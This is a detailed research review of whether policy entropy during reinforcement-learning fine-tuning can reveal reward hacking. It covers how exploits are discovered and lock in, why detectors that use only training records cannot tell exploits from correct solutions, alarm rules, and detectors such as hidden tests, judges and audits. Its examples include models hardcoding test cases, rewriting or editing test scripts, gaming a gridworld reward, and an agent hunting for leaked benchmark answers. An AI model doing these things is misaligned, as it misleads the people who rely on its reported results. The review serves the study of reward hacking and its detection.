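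Much of that 0.821 may come from recognising the training setting. In the most aggressive setting, 14.5% of pairs were hacking pairs, while the reference settings had none. The random split also put pairs from the same settings and prompts into both the training and test data. Ranking pairs only by their setting's overall hack rate would give an AUC of about 0.75. Length, repetition and distance from the reference model could help a classifier tell the settings apart.

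The main judge's earlier score had the most influence. A high earlier judge score and a low earlier reward each made a hacking label more likely. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because a response that happens to score high with the judge and low on the reward will tend to be followed by one with a lower judge score and a higher reward, which meets the definition of hacking. Repetition and diversity had smaller weights with mixed signs. More repetitive text before the change made hacking slightly less likely, the opposite of what we would expect if a collapse in variety predicted hacking, although Abahana warns against reading the weights causally.

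### When entropy stays level but answers stop depending on the prompt

A model can keep giving varied responses to each prompt while giving the same variety to all of them. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *RAGEN-v2* (2026), call this template collapse. They write X for everything the model sees before it reasons, Z for the reasoning it produces, and split the total uncertainty over reasoning into two parts:

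H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X), which entropy monitoring tracks, is the uncertainty about the reasoning that remains once the prompt is known. The mutual information, I(X; Z), is how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. The table applies the formula to four equally common prompts, with invented responses.

| Model's behaviour | H(Z given X) | I(X; Z) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
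| Eight texts for each prompt, all different | 2.08 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| The same eight texts for every prompt | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| One text for each prompt, all different | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| One text for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within-prompt entropy is the same in the first two rows, although in the second the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. It is also the same in the last two. A model that has converged on the right answer to each problem belongs in the third row, and one that rewrites the test function the same way every time belongs in the fourth. For exploits like this, mutual information would distinguish lock-in from healthy convergence, but entropy could not.

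Researchers can't calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so they estimate it by matching. For each piece of reasoning, the method calculates how likely the model would be to write it after each prompt in the batch, then checks whether the true prompt gives the highest likelihood. If the reasoning has stopped depending on the prompt, the match is right only by chance, or 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. The method needs no hack labels or second model, but it has to score every text against every prompt, which takes 1,024 scores for a batch of 8 prompts with 16 responses each.

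The agents were based on Qwen2.5-3B and trained on tasks including puzzles, mathematics and navigation. In runs without the remedy, matching accuracy fell early, before task success declined, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The +0.39 correlation is modest, but changing the strength of the entropy bonus or the penalty for drifting from the reference model mostly changed entropy and left mutual information the same. Checking whether responses had the right format did not reveal the problem either.

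Their explanation is that when all the responses to a prompt earn similar rewards, the task reward contributes little to the update, while the entropy bonus and the drift penalty still apply regardless of the prompt. Exploit lock-in also makes the rewards similar, and something like this may have happened to the household agents whose entropy recovered.

The study measured success, not hacking, so it doesn't show that mutual information detects exploits. Mutual information would probably miss hardcoding, because each hardcoded answer is specific to its prompt and easy to match to it. It could also raise false alarms on tasks with few possible answers. If half the correct responses are "yes", even a perfect model's answers reveal little about which question it was answering.

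### Innocent reasons for the same pattern

Entropy can collapse on unsolved prompts without any exploit. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes how a model under GRPO may solve some problems more often while its probability on others collapses onto wrong lines of reasoning. Entropy on those other problems would look like entropy on the unsolved prompts in the exploiting run, but their reward would stay at zero. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires per-prompt reward as well as per-prompt entropy.

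An over-trained starting model can have the same problem. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models given different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training on worked examples that often precedes reinforcement learning. Entropy was 0.227 nats after one pass through the examples and 0.120 after 5.8 passes, though the models could solve between 90% and 93% of problems when given 64 attempts. During GRPO, the ratio between the two models' "worst token entropy" grew from 4.3 at step 10 to 12.3 at step 400, as the over-trained model produced nearly identical responses within each group of eight.

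A rising reward on previously unsolved prompts can also come from legitimate learning. *MCPO* (2026) tests a training method that mainly protects performance on problems the model has already mastered. The share of prompts on which every response was wrong also fell, although the method does not target them, presumably because learning on other problems carried over. When a model first solves a hard prompt this way, its entropy on that prompt could follow the same path as it would for an exploit, and the reward would rise as well.

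*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that entropy on prompts fell during mathematics training, both on competition problems and, by less, on instruction-following prompts that the training never used. This entropy seems to be the model's uncertainty over the text of the prompt, not over its answer. Its average rank correlation with accuracy on the same prompts was only 0.07, which is a reason not to use such a measure here.

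A shared answer format is perhaps the most awkward case for the hypothesis because it meets every part of it. Training often rewards the model for putting its final answer in a fixed place or for writing code that compiles. The SimHack runs, like those of Wong and colleagues, gave a small reward for code that compiled. On a prompt the model never solves, responses differ in reward only by this amount, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies the difference, as it did with the household agents' prediction reward. Entropy may then fall on many unsolved prompts at once as responses converge on the same layout, even though the model is learning something its developers wanted.

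Comparing similarity before and after removing the common format would help, and so would measuring entropy separately on the opening, the reasoning and the final answer. A stronger check is a control run with the same small rewards but the loophole closed. Deng and colleagues' ten reference runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 133 GPU-hours together, so ten runs with the loophole and ten without would take roughly 270 GPU-hours, plus the time to sample the test prompts.

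As with average entropy, the comparison should use checkpoints with equal hack rates, taken while the exploit is still spreading. Once a model cheats on nearly every prompt, including those it could solve, the contrast between solved and unsolved prompts disappears. Deng and colleagues plan to release their responses and labels, which would allow a test of the similarity measurement without new training. Testing entropy would require saved checkpoints or new runs, because the text of a response does not record the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written instead. The formal limit on what training records can reveal about whether a rewarded answer is correct would also still apply to per-prompt entropy.

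## Does low entropy make hacking more likely?

Low entropy probably makes a model slower to find a rare exploit, and also slower to abandon one that dominates its behavior. Its effect on hacking therefore depends on when entropy falls, and on whether the exploit or the honest solution is harder to find. No published experiment appears to have varied entropy alone and recorded when hacking began. In the closest test, researchers added an entropy bonus to training, and the models settled on the same exploits as before.

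### Finding a rare exploit

Training cannot reinforce an exploit until the model has produced one. If each response to a prompt is an exploit with probability p, a group of n responses contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each response has a 1% chance of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one does is 15% for 16 responses and 47% for 64. A narrower policy gives rare behaviours less probability, so the model finds them later or never.

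Sampling temperature shows how large the effect can be. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. The table assumes that a single token determines whether a response is an exploit and that the model gives that token a 1% probability at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Exploit probability | At least one in 16 | At least one in 64 |
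|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 2% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 29% | 75% |

On this argument, an engineer who raises entropy to prevent collapse could bring hacking forward.

GRPO adds to the effect of group size. A lone success has an advantage of 3.75 in a group of 16 and about 7.9 in a group of 64. Averaged over the group, its weight in the update falls from 0.23 to 0.12, but the larger group is about four times as likely to contain such a success. Quadrupling the group therefore roughly doubles the expected push towards a rare behaviour that earns reward. This fits what Deng and colleagues found, that more responses per prompt can bring onset forward. But they sampled at temperature 0.7 in all their runs, so their results don't show what a change in entropy would do.

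How easily a model can find an exploit also matters outside training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle with a file containing the solution hidden in the filesystem. At the easiest level the file was trivial to find, and at the hardest it was encrypted and buried in a dense directory tree. The hack rate fell with each increase in difficulty. Two models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

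But in some training runs, discovery takes up little of the time before onset. At the starting rate in Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs (0.09%), the model would attempt its first hack after about five steps on average, but hacking didn't break out until 80 to 100 steps. Some early attempts presumably failed and earned nothing, but most of the delay was probably the time the exploit took to spread. If a narrower policy cut the initial rate tenfold, the average wait for a first attempt would grow to about 44 steps, which would usefully delay hacking but not prevent it.

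Variety also helps a model find honest solutions. Raising the temperature brings probabilities closer together, which favours whichever behaviour is rarer. If correct answers outnumber exploits by 100 to 1 at temperature 1, the ratio drops to about 46 to 1 at temperature 1.2, so exploits make up a larger share. The same change favours correct answers when they are the rarer behaviour.

### Leaving an exploit that dominates

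Once an exploit dominates, GRPO has almost nothing to learn from, because a group whose responses all earn the same reward produces no update. If the verifier accepts a share p of the responses to a prompt, a group of g responses has identical rewards with probability

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ

| Share of responses accepted | Identical rewards, groups of 8 | Identical rewards, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
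| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 97% | 78% | 61% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

If 97% of responses are exploits and the verifier rejects the rest, 61% of groups of 16 consist entirely of exploits and produce no update. The other 39% reinforce the exploit. For example, in a group with 15 exploits and one rejected response, the rejected response gets an advantage of −3.75 and each exploit gets +0.25.

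That rejected response may well have been an honest attempt. Suppose an honest attempt on a hard prompt succeeds 30% of the time, and a group contains one such attempt and 15 exploits. If the attempt succeeds, the verifier accepts all 16 responses and nothing changes. If it fails, GRPO sharply lowers its probability. Honest attempts in such groups can therefore lose probability but never gain it, and this continues for as long as the exploit is more reliable.

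The same arithmetic that keeps a model on an exploit also keeps it on correct solutions. If 97% of the responses are correct, 61% of groups of 16 again produce no update, and the rest make the failures less likely. An exploit that appears on such a prompt gains no advantage over the correct solutions, because it earns the same reward.

Moya and colleagues derive a version of this result for training without group normalisation. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct responses. Its rate of change is

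dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [leakage + hack bias]

Here p is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and the bracket contains the two terms of the feedback loop. Hack bias pulls the model towards exploits, and leakage can add to that pull or oppose it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the verifier accepts half the responses and 0.029 when it accepts 97%, so for the same bracket value, the mix of exploits and correct answers changes about nine times more slowly at 97%. As acceptance approaches 100%, the model tends to keep whatever mix it has, whether mostly exploits or mostly correct answers.

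A model can stay locked into an exploit without low token entropy, because 16 differently worded exploits with the same reward have zero advantages, just as 16 identical ones do. Low entropy also doesn't necessarily remove the differences that GRPO learns from. *RC-GRPO* (2026) tests a variant of GRPO for tool-using agents that conditions the model's responses on reward. In its best run, token entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037, yet reward improved and the responses within each group stayed diverse. In a run of ordinary GRPO from the same starting model, entropy rose from 0.029 to 0.066 and correlated with reward at +0.49. The lack of differences in reward keeps a model locked in, and low entropy contributes only if it makes the responses alike in strategy.

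### What theory predicts about adding entropy

Some theoretical work treats low entropy as a sign of stronger optimisation, and stronger optimisation as a cause of hacking. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an entropy-based method to vary how strongly a policy optimises a proxy, from choosing actions uniformly at random to fully maximising the proxy. In one of its examples, true reward rises at first, then falls once optimisation passes a critical point. Keeping entropy high would stop the policy before it reached that point.

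*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that a policy trained to maximise reward plus entropy also does well on every reward function that is not much lower than the training reward for any state or action. This protects against small errors in the reward, but the guarantee may not cover an exploit that earns full marks from the verifier and deserves none.

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, we can calculate what a related kind of restraint does. Suppose training includes a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the reference model. At the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to

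reference probability · exp(R/β)

Correct answers and exploits both have R = 1, so they grow by the same factor. If the reference model gives 36% correct answers and 4% exploits on a prompt, the optimum gives 58% and 6.4% when the penalty weight β is 1, and 89% and 9.9% when β is 0.2. Weakening the penalty produces more exploits, but also more correct answers, and the ratio stays at nine to one.

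The penalty matters more on a prompt the model never solves. Suppose 0.1% of the model's responses to such a prompt exploit the verifier and the rest fail. At the optimum, 13% of responses are exploits when β is 0.2, and 96% are when β is 0.1. A strong penalty therefore limits exploits on hard prompts, but it would limit a correct solution that started at 0.1% just as much. This agrees with the proof by Moya and colleagues that a method using only the policy and the verifier cannot guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers.

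### What happened when researchers added entropy

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested an entropy bonus on models that learn to exploit their reward. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid-based tests for reinforcement learning agents, into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO. In the two tests with a flawed reward, training optimises an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted.

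In one of these tests, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth on a single arrow tile. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, observed reward settled at about 22 and hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. None of the models had such a gap between observed and hidden reward before training.

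With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same exploits. With 0.1, they produced incoherent text and their reward swung between large negative values. In another test, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Longer histories and a method that assigned credit to individual steps didn't help.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that a token-level bonus produces local variation in wording, but that escaping these exploits would take a sustained commitment to a different course of action. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a lap takes eight moves and a locked-in agent makes the right move 10% of the time at each step. It would complete a lap once in 100 million attempts. Doubling the chance at every step raises this to about once in 390,000, which is still too rare for training to reinforce. An exploit such as writing a run_tests() function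 needs only one unlikely choice. Extra token entropy may therefore help a model find simple exploits more than long honest solutions.

The experiment is a limited test of entropy's role because Çağatan and Zhao show no curves for these runs and report neither the entropy the bonus produced nor the step at which the exploit took over. The models also found the exploits almost immediately, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether entropy speeds up the discovery of rare ones. It does suggest that a modest entropy bonus is not enough to make a model abandon an exploit.

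Jin and colleagues trained with sampling temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and also found that a penalty for drifting from the reference model didn't prevent collapse. But they rewarded low token entropy itself, so their results don't show how entropy affects other exploits.

An entropy coefficient also doesn't control entropy reliably. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same coefficient. Entropy fell on a dataset of mathematics problems and rose sharply on one that mixed mathematics with code. Raising the upper clipping threshold gave steadier results on both. Park and colleagues found that clipping shifts entropy even when rewards are random, so comparing hack rates across clipping settings would require recording entropy in each run.

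Petrenko and colleagues' method adjusts the advantages to keep entropy near a target, which suits this experiment better than a fixed entropy bonus. Applying it to the LeetCode loophole at three entropy targets, with ten seeds each, would take about 240 to 360 GPU-hours, based on the compute Wong and colleagues report. If the discovery argument is right, hacking should begin earlier at higher targets. To test whether low entropy makes an exploit harder to leave, researchers could close the loophole once hacking dominates and compare how quickly each group returns to honest solutions.

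### Does cautious training before reinforcement learning speed up hacking?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that training a model to stay close to its reference model makes it hack more later, because the training reduces its entropy. They first trained Qwen3-14B at β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. As in the formula above, a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. They call this conservatism.

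They then continued training each model online, on its own responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true objective was accuracy on the problems. To measure hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward. They call this difference the Goodhart gap and summed it over the steps where it was positive.

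| Measure | β = 0.310 | β = 1.000 | β = 2.379 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total positive gap | 31.1 | 43.0 | 145.8 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| Entropy change during online training (nats) | about −0.004 | about 0 | about +0.0025 |

The total gap rises with β, as the paper claims, but three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance (p < 0.05) is not possible with three runs. A power law fits the three totals exactly, but the paper acknowledges that this is by construction, since the law has three free constants.

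The gap is hard to interpret. It was negative for most of the run, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of hacking. In the run with the smallest β, it reached about −3 million, probably because the formula divided by a starting value close to zero. If the first batch contained no correct answers, the formula would divide later accuracies by about 0.00000012, and an accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of about −3 million. Since the total ignores negative gaps, such a run would show almost no hacking whatever the model did. This may partly explain the low total for the least conservative model.

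After DPO, all three models had an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82 nats, and a difference of about 0.01 nats is a weak explanation for a 4.7-fold difference in the total gap. Sahoo and colleagues measured entropy on a probe set the size of the square root of the test set, rounded up, which gives 37 prompts for GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. As written, their formula averages over the tokens of the prompts, not of the responses. During online training, the model with the most measured hacking gained entropy, while the one with the least lost some.

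The runs differed in their online phase as well as their starting models, because the online phase penalized drift from the starting checkpoint with a coefficient that was also proportional to β. Any effect of β could therefore have come from the online phase.

The theoretical support also has a problem. Proposition 5.1 states that entropy never rises as β increases, but its proof concludes that entropy never falls. The proof starts from the optimum given earlier, in which β acts as a temperature. The appendix nevertheless presents the proof as confirmation of the proposition.

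The proof also leaves out a term for the reference model's probabilities, and with that term included, entropy can rise or fall. Suppose a reference model chooses between two responses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. The table shows the entropy at the optimum when DPO's implied reward is 1 for one response and 0 for the other.

| Preferred response | β = 0.310 | β = 1.000 | β = 2.379 |
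|---|---|---|---|
| The likely one (0.9) | 0.028 | 0.166 | 0.248 |
| The unlikely one (0.1) | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.413 |

Entropy rises with β when the preferred response was already likely and falls when that response was unlikely. In reinforcement learning, the direction also depends on how likely the rewarded behaviour was at the start. A narrow starting policy may still hack sooner, but this study gives little reason to believe it.

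### Screening models by entropy before reinforcement learning

A model's entropy before reinforcement learning may predict whether it can learn from GRPO. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B after 1 to 5.8 passes of fine-tuning. Before GRPO, the longest-trained version had the highest success rate on single attempts (18.7%, against 15.1% for the shortest-trained), but it did worst afterwards. At its best during GRPO, it solved 48% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 81% for the shortest-trained version.

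The paper proposes flagging any model whose entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18 nats. It measures entropy only for the first token of the response, averaged over 40 problems. Across 15 runs (five versions with three seeds each), this entropy had a rank correlation of +0.69 with the best result during GRPO. A second check, at step 150, flags a run if entropy has fallen by more than half since step 10. Stopping a flagged run there would save 250 of its 400 steps.

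The formula for groups with identical rewards explains this too, because it also applies at low solve rates. With groups of eight, more than half of all groups have identical rewards once the model solves fewer than 8.3% of its attempts. The longest-trained version had fallen to 2% by step 200, when about 85% of its groups contained only failures. It can learn from as few of its groups as a model whose responses the verifier accepts 98% of the time, but it earns almost no reward. Larger groups help only a little, because doubling the group size only halves the solve rate below which most groups give the model nothing to learn from.

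The 0.18 cutoff is tentative, since it was chosen using the same Qwen models. It flags the version with 1.9 passes, which the paper recommends because it solved the most problems after GRPO in a fuller evaluation. In that evaluation, the Qwen version with an entropy of 0.227 solved fewer problems after GRPO than before, while a larger DeepSeek model with an entropy of 0.185 improved slightly. The DeepSeek models solved 35% to 41% of single attempts before GRPO, which may explain their success better than their entropy does.

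Raising entropy artificially didn't restore the ability to learn. Researchers retrained the longest-trained version with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Before GRPO, the retrained version solved 60% of single attempts, the most of any version. At its best during GRPO, however, it solved only 21% of problems within ten attempts, the fewest of any version. The extra probability went to arbitrary tokens instead of alternative solutions. A penalty for drifting from the reference model also lowered the results of both versions tested.

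The screen predicts stalled training, not hacking. The paper measured how many problems the models solved, and it did not label exploits or give the models a known loophole. A model that stalls because it earns no reward is in the opposite situation from one that has locked onto an exploit and earns reward nearly every time.

A loophole could change the outcome for a model the screen flags. If its responses are so alike that it never samples the exploit, it would stay stuck. If it does sample the exploit in a group where every other response fails, the exploit would get a large advantage. Wu and Tang found that a shortage of honest reward made hacking start earlier, so the second outcome is plausible, but nobody has tested the screen on a task with a loophole.

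## Can an alarm built on entropy tell an exploit from a correct solution?

An entropy alarm cannot be guaranteed to tell an exploit from a correct solution, and neither can any other alarm that uses only the training record. The same run, with the same entropy curve, can be full of exploits or free of them, depending on facts that the verifier never checks. An entropy alarm might still beat chance in a particular environment, but no published study appears to have measured how often one would. The alarm rules that engineers have described are meant to detect stalled training, not reward hacking.

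### Why one training record fits two answers

Moya and colleagues prove this limit for a verifier that stays fixed during training and never rejects a correct response, so its only mistakes are accepting exploits. For a response y to prompt x, R(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 otherwise, and c(x, y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm uses R and has no access to c.

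The same reward R is consistent with many assignments of correctness c. A rejected response must be wrong, but an accepted one could be right or wrong. Ten accepted responses therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments, ranging from all ten being correct solutions to all ten being exploits.

The proof assumes a record of every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters, token probabilities and gradients, and anything an engineer computes from them. This includes average entropy, per-prompt entropy changes and the similarity between answers. It does not include strategy entropy, because someone has to identify which responses are exploits before calculating it.

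Proposition 4.1 is about detecting that exploits exist at all. Imagine two worlds with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random numbers. In the clean world, every accepted response is correct. In the hacked world, some accepted responses are exploits. Training goes the same way in both:

1. The same model and the same random numbers produce the same response to the same prompt.
2. The verifier gives the same verdict, because R does not depend on c.
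3. The algorithm makes the same update, because it uses only the record.
4. The two models are still identical, so the next step matches too.

Every entropy value is therefore the same in both worlds, so an alarm goes off in both or in neither. Over many random draws, the alarm's detection rate (how often it goes off in the hacked world) equals its false-alarm rate (how often it goes off in the clean one), even if we log more steps or more quantities. For example, an alarm set to go off when entropy halves might do so 70% of the time in the hacked world, but it would do so equally often in the clean one.

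Proposition 4.2 applies to an engineer who already knows that some accepted responses are exploits and wants to find them. For any assignment c₁ under which the model produces both solutions and exploits, swapping the label of every accepted response gives a second assignment, c₂ = R − c₁, that also fits the verdicts and contains exploits. A monitor that marks low-entropy responses as exploits gives each response the same label under both assignments, but that label is correct under only one of them. The monitor's two error probabilities therefore add up to 1, so under at least one assignment it does no better than a coin toss, with an error probability of 1/2 or more.

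Moya and colleagues also simulated training on a simple problem in which the model makes one choice per prompt. Exploits made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the accepted responses at the start. Correctness rose in the 10% run, rose and then fell in the 30% run, and fell throughout in the 50% run. Reward rose in all three runs, so an engineer could not have detected the drops in correctness from the reward curves alone.

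### What the limit leaves open

This is a worst-case result. No monitor can be right under every assignment of "correct" and "exploit" that fits the verdicts, but many of those assignments are absurd. One of them counts a lookup table of four expected outputs as the correct answer to a general programming task and a working function as the exploit. Anyone who understands the task can rule that out. Moya and colleagues note that the argument no longer applies once knowledge of the task excludes the assignments that the proof relies on.

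Real exploits may also differ statistically from correct solutions. If the exploits in an environment are nearly always short and stereotyped, an entropy alarm could detect them there far better than chance. But engineers can learn whether this is the case only from runs with labelled exploits, and the pattern may not hold in another environment, since not every exploit lowers entropy.

The limit still holds without the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response, because dropping it only adds possible assignments and the indistinguishable ones remain. The result does not cover changing the verifier during training. Adding tests, for example, provides information that the old verdicts did not contain.

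### What a weak signal is worth

A signal that is better than chance can still be nearly useless. Suppose 20% of training runs end in hacking, and entropy halves in 90% of the hacking runs and 80% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 runs, an alarm that goes off when entropy halves would go off in 180 of the 200 hacking runs and 640 of the 800 clean ones. Only 180 of the 820 alarms, or 22%, would be correct, so an alarm would raise an engineer's estimate of the chance that a run ends in hacking from 20% to 22%.

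The odds of hacking after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. Here that gives 0.25 × (0.90 / 0.80) = 0.28, which is the same 22% probability. In the worst case that Moya and colleagues describe, the ratio is exactly 1, so an alarm doesn't change the estimate.

The absence of an alarm is a little more informative than an alarm. Of the 180 runs without an alarm, 20 (11%) are hacking. But an engineer who inspected only the runs with alarms would skip just 18% of all runs and would miss one hacking run in ten.

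In the table, the detection rate stays at 90% while the false-alarm rate varies. The last column uses the share of runs that hacked in the easier LeetCode experiments, six out of ten.

| Clean runs with an alarm | Chance of hacking after an alarm, if 20% of runs hack | Chance of hacking after an alarm, if 60% of runs hack |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 63% |
| 50% | 31% | 73% |
| 22.5% | 50% | 86% |
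| 10% | 69% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 98% |

If a model hacks its reward in one run out of five, the alarm has to stay silent in more than three-quarters of clean runs for hacking to be as likely as not when it goes off. That is a hard standard for entropy to meet, because entropy fell early in all 11 of the healthy models that Cui and colleagues trained.

### Alarm rules in use

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, use one of the few alarms with a written definition. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. At update u, their alarm requires both of these conditions:

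H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H

|ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

H̄ is a moving average of token entropy over w updates, and ā is the same average for the answer score, which a language-model judge gives by comparing the agent's final answer with the known one. The alarm fires only if, for P checks in a row, H̄ has dropped by at least δ_H since the previous window while ā has moved by no more than δ_a. The engineer chooses w, P, δ_H and δ_a.

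Requiring several checks before raising an alarm matters because each run has many chances to produce a false one. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 20 checks produce at least one false alarm in 64% of clean runs.

When the alarm goes off, training returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate cut by a quarter. In the main run, that checkpoint was step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the validation score ended higher than in the original run, which continued without the rollback. This was a single run, and both settings changed together, so it is unclear which change helped.

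Tai and colleagues require a flat score because entropy should fall when an agent becomes confident in something useful. That requirement makes sense for catching stalled training, but it prevents the alarm from catching an exploit as it spreads, because the reward is rising then. The table shows how the alarm would behave in four situations, assuming the exploit lowers entropy.

| Situation | Entropy | Training score | Performance on a complete check | Alarm |
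|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled training | Falls | Flat | Flat | Goes off |
| Healthy learning | Falls | Rises | Rises | Silent |
| Exploit spreading | Falls | Rises | Flat or falling | Silent |
| Exploit dominant | Flat | Flat and high | Flat and low | Silent |

Healthy learning and a spreading exploit differ only in their results on the complete check, which the alarm does not use. If the second condition were reversed, so that the alarm went off when entropy fell and the score rose, it would catch the exploit but also flag every healthy run. The original alarm might go off briefly at the end of an exploit's takeover, when the score has levelled off and entropy is still falling, but a healthy run that reaches its ceiling would also set it off.

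Going back to an earlier checkpoint could also fail to stop an exploit, because the loophole is still there and the model may find it again.

One of the agent's training attempts shows how little a score can reveal about the way an agent reached its answer. At step 16, the agent had to count the red life rings in a photograph of a hotel pool. Its 30th tool call, a search for the address of the input image, returned a page about BrowseComp-V³, a public benchmark. The agent then added the benchmark's name to its searches and visited GitHub and Hugging Face pages, stating that its goal was to find the question and its answer. It tried again around its 56th call. In its last two calls, it searched for the scene and then for a particular hotel, and it correctly answered two.

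Tai and colleagues credit those last two searches for the progress. An answer copied from the benchmark would have earned the same score from the judge. The attempt also wouldn't look like an entropy collapse, since the agent tried many different searches over 75 calls. For their formal evaluation, they blocked benchmark repositories and public answer pages, a defence that depends on knowing what the exploit is.

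*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the other documented case, the search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070. This 63% fall would have set off an alarm set at half the starting value. Reward can look flat but acceptable while learning stalls in this way. The alarm in *Long-MDR* would catch this failure, which involves no exploit.

Verma also claims that entropy underlay every reward hack in the book's search-agent experiments, which goes further than the evidence. In the hacking run, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so comparing reward with accuracy exposes the problem. When reward rises while evaluation results fall, the book's own troubleshooting guide likewise recommends checking the reward's components and the agent's behaviour. The guide includes entropy among the first checks only for runs in which entropy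 collapses and then explodes.

The rest of the book gives reasons to be cautious about using entropy as a general alarm. In a later version of the search agent, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points between steps 500 and 750. In another family of runs, low entropy accompanied productive learning. In a run without the Clip-Cov method, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. Verma therefore advises reading entropy together with validation results.

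### Detectors that add information

Any detector that works needs information about correctness from a source other than the verdicts. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared several such sources on the same solutions. They gave 154 hard programming problems to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, coding agents that could read and edit the test files. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. A person then reviewed the flagged solutions.

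On the 145 problems with a clear specification, the three agents hacked five times. Four solutions hardcoded test cases, and one agent modified the testing script. The hidden tests flagged nine solutions: two hacks, three heuristics that worked on many inputs but did not solve the problem, and four honest attempts that each contained a mistake.

The hidden tests caught two of the five hacks, but that rate understates their value during training. Two of the missed hacks also failed the visible tests, so they would have earned no reward. The third was the edited script, and the solution submitted with it was correct. The hidden tests therefore caught every wrong, hardcoded solution that training would have reinforced. They did worse on heuristics, three of which passed every visible and hidden test.

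Language-model judges did better. Each judge received the problem and the final solution, then classified the solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-5 gave one false alarm and caught every hack that people had confirmed, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four. The sample is small, with 12 confirmed hacks among 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. People reviewed only flagged solutions and a few others, so the count would leave out a hack that every method missed.

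Nine other problems had tests that rejected some valid answers, which breaks the assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response. Codex hardcoded test cases on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. GPT-5 also made more errors on them, with two false alarms and two misses, although Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of these arguable. An agent that cannot earn reward honestly has more reason to cheat, and its cheating is harder to distinguish from an attempt to work around a faulty test.

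*EvilGenie* tested finished agents that were not being trained against the judge. A judge may become less accurate when models are trained against it, since the models in Wong and colleagues' runs moved to exploits that the monitor missed.

#### Audits of sampled answers

An audit reveals whether one accepted response is actually correct, which halves the number of possible ways to label the accepted responses as correct or exploits. Audits can also estimate how common exploits are. If a share q of accepted responses are exploits, n random audits miss all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding at least one exploit therefore requires about 60 audits if q = 5% and about 300 if q = 1%. In a run that generates 256 responses per step, auditing 60 responses every ten steps covers 2.3% of the output.

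A small audit is enough to show that an exploit exists, but not to measure the hack rate precisely or follow its growth from 5% to 8%. According to Verma, the 95% margin of error for a rate near one half is about ±10 percentage points with 100 samples and ±4.4 points with 500.

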